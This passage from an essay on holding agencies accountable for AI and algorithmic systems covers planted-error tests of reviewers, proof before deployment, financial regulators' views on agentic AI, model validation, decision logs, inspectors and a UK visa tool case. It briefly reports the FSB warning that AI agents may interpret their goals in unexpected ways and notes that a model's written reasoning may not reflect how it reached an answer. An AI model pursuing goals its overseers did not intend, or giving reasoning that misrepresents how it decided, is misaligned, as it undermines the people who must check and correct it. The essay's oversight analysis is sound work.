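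The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If real errors are subtler and the team catches only 35% of them, the same override rate implies that the system is wrong in about 9% of cases. The agency should therefore build its test cases from real mistakes it discovered later, and add new kinds when the software changes. It should also keep planted errors rare, like real ones.

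### What testing costs

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether staff catch errors. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but neither fact shows that staff catch errors. Tests can show this, but they require specialists in psychology and research methods. The results may not apply to another agency, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

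Reviewers' time would be a small part of the work. With one planted error per 1,000 alerts, a team that handles 3,000 alerts a day would see 50 planted errors in about 17 days and, at a minute each, spend less than an hour on them. Reviewing the 2,000 sound recommendations would take about 33 hours, although the agency could use real cases for these if it later learned the right answers. Preparing the false files would take much longer, because experienced reviewers will quickly spot a file that looks artificial.

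An agency can test reviewers by planting a file with the wrong passport number, because a good reviewer should reject it. It can't test them this way on a strike whose expected civilian deaths are borderline excessive, since careful lawyers might disagree about the right answer. A team could therefore score well on factual errors and still defer to the system on the hardest judgments.

The tests also record how people work, and managers may be tempted to use the results against them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will aim for whatever it measures. Each reviewer also sees too few planted errors to be ranked fairly. If ten reviewers share 50 errors equally, each sees five, and someone who normally catches 70% will catch two or fewer about one time in six by chance. A poor team result is a good reason to reduce the caseload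 or improve the records before blaming anyone.

### Planting errors in live operations

An airport X-ray machine can insert a picture of a weapon into a scan and tell the screener it was a test as soon as she responds, so nobody opens the passenger's bag because of the picture. A border or police agency could do the same with test files about invented people. The software would stop each test case before any order is sent and tell the reviewer the answer at once. Someone outside the team should hold a list of the test cases in case the software fails to stop one.

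Even a safe test takes attention away from real work, and reviewers may begin to dismiss strange cases as probable tests. They may also mistake a test for a real case. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

No agency should plant a false target in a system connected to weapons. A military unit can instead test its staff on a separate copy with the same screens, the same time limits and a long queue of old targets, some of which have become schools or clinics. The staff will know it is an exercise and will probably catch more errors than they would in a war, so a poor result would be especially worrying.

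## How can the organisation itself be held to account?

Suppose a test shows that an agency's reviewers catch only a third of planted errors. The reviewers can't fix this, because they didn't buy the system, set the caseload or decide how many people to hire. Somebody above them has to change those things or stop using the system, and somebody outside the agency may have to insist on it.

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make it less likely that an organisation is held to account. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, and found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms. In his view, most of the evidence suggests that people can't. A government can then adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, even though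 the check doesn't work.

Leaders can also take credit for the algorithm and blame the reviewer. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of software that scored job seekers, but when the public became concerned, it called the software a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

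Green's view of reviewers is too pessimistic for some security tasks, since the West Point cadets and Australian trainees mostly resisted wrong advice. But an agency that cites human review as a safeguard should still have to show that the review works, and none of the policies Green surveyed required this before deployment. He also points out that good reviewers can't make a system acceptable if nobody should use it. For example, removing every false match from a mass surveillance programme would make the programme harder to oppose.

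### Proof before deployment

Green would require the agency to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it. The report would explain why the algorithm suits the decision, how reliable it is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. The agency would also test whether people make better decisions with the system, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. Finally, it would publish the report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

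In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration was developing CAPPS II, a system that would have checked air passengers against commercial and government databases and given each a risk level. Congress barred the agency from deploying it until the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, had reported on eight issues, including accuracy, abuse and redress. In February 2004 the GAO found that the agency had fully dealt with only one of them, by setting up an internal oversight board. The government cancelled CAPPS II later that year.

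Its simpler successor, Secure Flight, didn't start until 2009. Until then, airlines kept doing the watchlist checks themselves, which produced many false matches. Requiring proof first can therefore keep a bad method in use for longer. Secrecy is another difficulty, since an agency can't publish everything about how it looks for terrorists. It could publish the system's purpose, its false alarm rate and the results of its reviewer tests, and show the rest to a committee with security clearance.

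### The argument among financial regulators

Banks use AI to look for fraud and money laundering, and their regulators spent much of 2026 debating human oversight. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Participants said AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several added that their usual model validation, which depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not keep up as such systems spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

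Some officials agree. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports similar views from executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. They consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They say firms should instead make people responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have before using AI.

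This puts responsibility where Green wants it, but it doesn't help someone whom the system is harming today. Suppose mixed-up files lead a border agency to detain 100 innocent travellers a year. Even if its engineers find and fix the fault in three months, the agency will already have detained about 25 people, each of whom needed an officer who could open the file and release them. Gaube and colleagues treat stopping a single wrong output and redesigning the system as separate jobs, and argue that effective oversight often needs both.

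The FSB has moved towards requiring both. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered firms options ranging from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that shuts the system down. In its final guidance in October, the FSB called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

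A border agency could follow the same approach by letting an agent gather records freely but requiring a person's approval before anyone detains a traveller. It would also need a plan for switching the system off. Members of an advisory group pointed out in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that a kill switch could stop payments across the financial system. At a border, a shutdown could leave officers with no watchlist to check, so they would need a manual method and practice using it.

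### Who does what, and with what power

The table sets out nine ways to make an organisation answer for its system, each in a fairly strong form.

| Mechanism | Who does what | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior owner | One executive answers for the system, its staffing and its results | From purchase to retirement | Can stop the system; faces a personal penalty for neglect |
| Independent validation | Experts who neither built the system nor gain from it test it | Before use, after changes and at regular intervals | Can block or restrict use |
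| Impact assessment | The agency describes who could suffer harm, and an outsider checks its reasoning | Before purchase and before any new use | The outsider can refuse approval |
| Public register | The agency publishes the system's purpose, supplier and error rates | Before use, then yearly | An auditor can penalise missing or false entries |
| Decision log | The software records each case, and a separate unit keeps the records | At every step | The team under review can't alter or delete them |
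| Incident reporting | Staff report errors and near misses to a central body | Within days | The body can order a pause and warn other users |
| Inspectors with security clearance | Outsiders read secret files and question staff | Whenever they choose | Can compel evidence and order changes |
| Procurement terms | The supplier provides test results, audit access and notice of updates | Before signing and throughout the contract | The agency can withhold payment or leave |
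| Complaint and redress | An independent tribunal hears the person affected | Within hours for a detention, otherwise within weeks | Can order release, correction and compensation |

Real versions are usually weaker, most often because the people who find a fault can only recommend a change.

### How banks validate their models

Since 2011, American banks have followed guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The central idea of the new guidance is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need independence and enough standing in the organisation for managers to act on what they find.

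Validators examine whether a model's design and data make sense, compare its output with what later happened, and check whether its performance declines as conditions change. They normally finish the first validation before anyone uses the model. If the need is urgent, the bank can start using the model earlier, but it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting how they use it. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models. The same principles apply to models the bank buys, even if the supplier won't reveal the code.

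Testing can stop an organisation from deploying a bad model. The FSB's draft describes a large bank that developed a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing one. In tests, the new model didn't consistently perform better, and its training data turned out to be unlike the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one.

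However, the American guidance has become easier to ignore. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI and agents, on which the regulators plan to request information, according to KPMG. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, the part of banking closest to security work, among the documents the guidance rescinded.

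In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, introduced its own principles in *PS6/23* (2023). They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital needs with their own models. A bank should rank its models by risk, have independent staff validate them and give a senior manager overall responsibility. Several firms at the roundtables called these principles pragmatic. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that the PRA extended them to stress-testing models in April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank intends to develop them further for AI.

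A security agency could copy most of this, but comparing assessments with real outcomes would be much harder, because the agency rarely learns whether an assessment was right. Its validators would also have less support. A bank's validators are usually its own employees, but an outside supervisor can demand their reports. The bank also loses money if a lending model is bad, whereas when a border agency's model flags innocent people, most of the harm falls on those travellers.

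### A senior owner and a useful contract

British financial regulators can fine senior managers personally for failing to take reasonable steps in the area they are responsible for. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the bank properly checked its supplier's readiness.

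Agencies that buy AI often depend on a supplier's assurances, as happened in this case, although it did not involve AI. A similar rule would give the executive in charge of a border system a strong reason to ask whether anyone had tested it on real records. The rule would work only if she also controlled the budget and could stop the system, because otherwise she would be another person blamed for decisions she didn't make.

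She also needs a contract that lets her get information from the supplier. The FSB draft recommends terms that give the buyer rights to information, access and audit, and a way to end the arrangement. Notice of updates matters too, because suppliers often change their models at short notice, according to members of the Bank of England's advisory group. A model that passed validation in January could behave differently in March. The contract could let the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

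A small police force can't easily win such terms from a large technology company. At the roundtables, several firms suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Police forces could also act together, by buying through one national contract. They might need to do this early, because participants warned that suppliers may become harder to replace once agents are part of a firm's main processes.

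### Do agencies complete their assessments and registers?

An impact assessment can change a plan only if the agency does it before committing. In 2016 the GAO found that the FBI had used face-recognition searches for years before the government published the required privacy assessments. More recently, the CBP social media tool in DHS's inventory was already operating while its impact assessment was unfinished. Firms at the Bank of England roundtables complained that data protection assessments slowed their projects. Some of that delay is probably waste, but some is unavoidable if assessments are to stop any projects.

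Registers have similar problems. In December 2023 the GAO examined the AI inventories of 20 US federal agencies and found that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate information. When it then looked at DHS's use of AI in cybersecurity, officials said that one of the two examples the department had listed wasn't AI. Britain made its register of algorithmic tools compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee reported that it held only 33 entries in January 2025.

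The best measurement of how organisations respond to audit requirements comes from hiring. A New York City law requires employers who use certain automated tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Researchers checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself.

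An agency that decides for itself whether its software counts as AI can leave systems off an AI register. A better register would cover any software that scores or flags people, whatever the method. An auditor could then compare the entries with the agency's contracts and payments to find unregistered systems.

### What a decision log must hold

In the earlier example, an agency detained a traveller because a data supplier had mixed up her file with a smuggler's. To reconstruct that decision a year later, an investigator would need:

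- copies of the records the software used, with their sources and dates
- the version of the model, the threshold for a flag and, for a language model, its instructions and settings
- the score or report itself
- what the reviewer saw on her screen, including any explanation and any warning about missing data
- who the reviewer was, which records she opened, how long she spent and how many other cases she had that day
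- what she decided, her reasons, and anyone else who approved it
- what officers did next, what they found, and any later complaint or correction

The copies are essential because someone may have corrected the file since. With only a link to the file, the investigator would find a law-abiding woman's record beside a high score that nobody could explain. The log must also keep the original output, because a language model can give a different answer when run again.

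An agent's log needs more detail. Under the FSB's draft, a firm would give each agent its own identifier and record the data and tools it used, its reasoning at each decision point and the final outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for the whole chain from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should treat it only as a record of what the model wrote.

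Storing the log would cost little. A team that handles 3,000 alerts a day produces about 1.1 million entries a year, which at one megabyte each would fit on a single ordinary hard disk. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the log would hold details of many innocent people. The agency could limit who may open it and delete entries after a fixed period, but that period has to be longer than the time people have to complain. The EU's six-month minimum would be too short for this investigator.

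A complete log would have let US Central Command say whether anyone used AI to choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

### Inspectors who can see secret files

From 2006 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the permission of a secret court. Each day its computers compared new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. The court had allowed searches only for numbers that the NSA had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers realised at a briefing that the list didn't follow this rule, and they told the court. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the court's standard.

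The judge had the power to act, and for about six months the NSA had to seek the court's approval for individual searches. But the court had relied for more than two years on the agency's own inaccurate descriptions of the list. The NSA later reported that no single person there had fully understood the system's technical design. Besides access to secrets, the court needed somebody to compare the actual list with the rule.

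The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board can only advise, but Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to function fully. The NSA's list relied on simple matching rather than AI, and an AI system would have been harder to inspect.

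A local inspector can also be effective. The Los Angeles police used a points system to list "chronic offenders" whom officers should watch. People received points for things such as gang membership and arrests for violent crime, plus one for each recent police stop, so watching someone more closely could raise their score. In March 2019 the inspector general of the city's police commission found that 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Police records were too inconsistent to show whether the programme had reduced crime. The programme had run for about eight years, and the department ended it within weeks of these findings.

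In that case the inspector's findings were public, the civilian commission had authority over the police, and campaigners had spent years demanding information about the programme. It is hard to know how much each contributed, but a secret report would have put much less pressure on the department.

### Reporting mistakes and correcting them

Inspectors usually arrive late, so an organisation also needs its own staff to report problems. A reviewer who has just cleared a mixed-up file may be the only person who knows that the supplier makes this mistake. If she tells a central body, it can warn the other agencies that buy the same data. The FSB's draft recommends that financial firms share near misses as well as incidents.

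A reviewer may keep quiet if a report could harm her career. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s through a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A security agency could offer its reviewers similar protection, except for deliberate abuse. The central body should also have the power to order a pause, since otherwise the team that made the mistake decides whether it was serious.

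The person affected can also report a mistake, if the agency gives her a proper answer. For years, the American redress programme would not tell people whether they were on the no-fly list. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled this process unconstitutional. The government then began to tell American citizens and permanent residents, but not visitors from abroad, whether they were on the list, and in some cases to summarise the reasons.

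Complaints also reveal only some kinds of error. A wrongly detained traveller will probably complain, but nobody complains about a smuggler who got through. An agency that judged its system by complaints alone could reduce them by flagging fewer people, even if it missed more threats.

### A British visa tool, from launch to withdrawal

In 2015 the British Home Office began using a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. Officers still made every decision themselves, but they examined red applications most closely. Nationality was one of the factors, and applicants from countries on a secret list were more likely to get a red rating.

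An impact assessment could have opened the use of nationality to challenge before the tool launched. The tool might still have used nationality, because British law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions. But under a scheme like Green's, the Home Office would have had to defend the choice in public and show that officers could recognise a wrong rating.

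Campaigners later argued that the tool reinforced its own ratings, because past refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally likely to break the rules. Officers look closely at applications from the first country and refuse 20%, but look briefly at those from the second and refuse 5%. The refusal figures make the first country seem four times as risky. An independent validator could detect this by removing the colour ratings from a random sample and giving officers the same time for every application. If the two refusal rates moved closer, the ratings and the extra scrutiny would explain at least part of the gap.

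In 2017 the government's own inspector of borders and immigration warned of a different failure. Officers might look for reasons to confirm the tool's rating, which could make the tool the decision-maker in practice. He could only make recommendations, and the Home Office kept using the tool for three more years. If he had had the power to order a test, he could have given officers some applications with the wrong colour rating and measured how often they followed it.

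Other mechanisms might have helped individual applicants. A public register could have disclosed, without naming the countries, that the tool used nationality. A refused applicant generally didn't know her colour rating, and most visitors had no right of appeal, so few could have challenged it. A tribunal with access to a decision log could have checked whether the officer had any reason for the refusal apart from the rating.

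The Home Office stopped using the tool only when it faced a lawsuit. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove argued that the tool was discriminatory. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office suspended the tool and promised to redesign it, without accepting the allegations. No judge ruled on whether the tool had been lawful, and the officials who kept it running after the inspector's warning never had to defend that decision in court.
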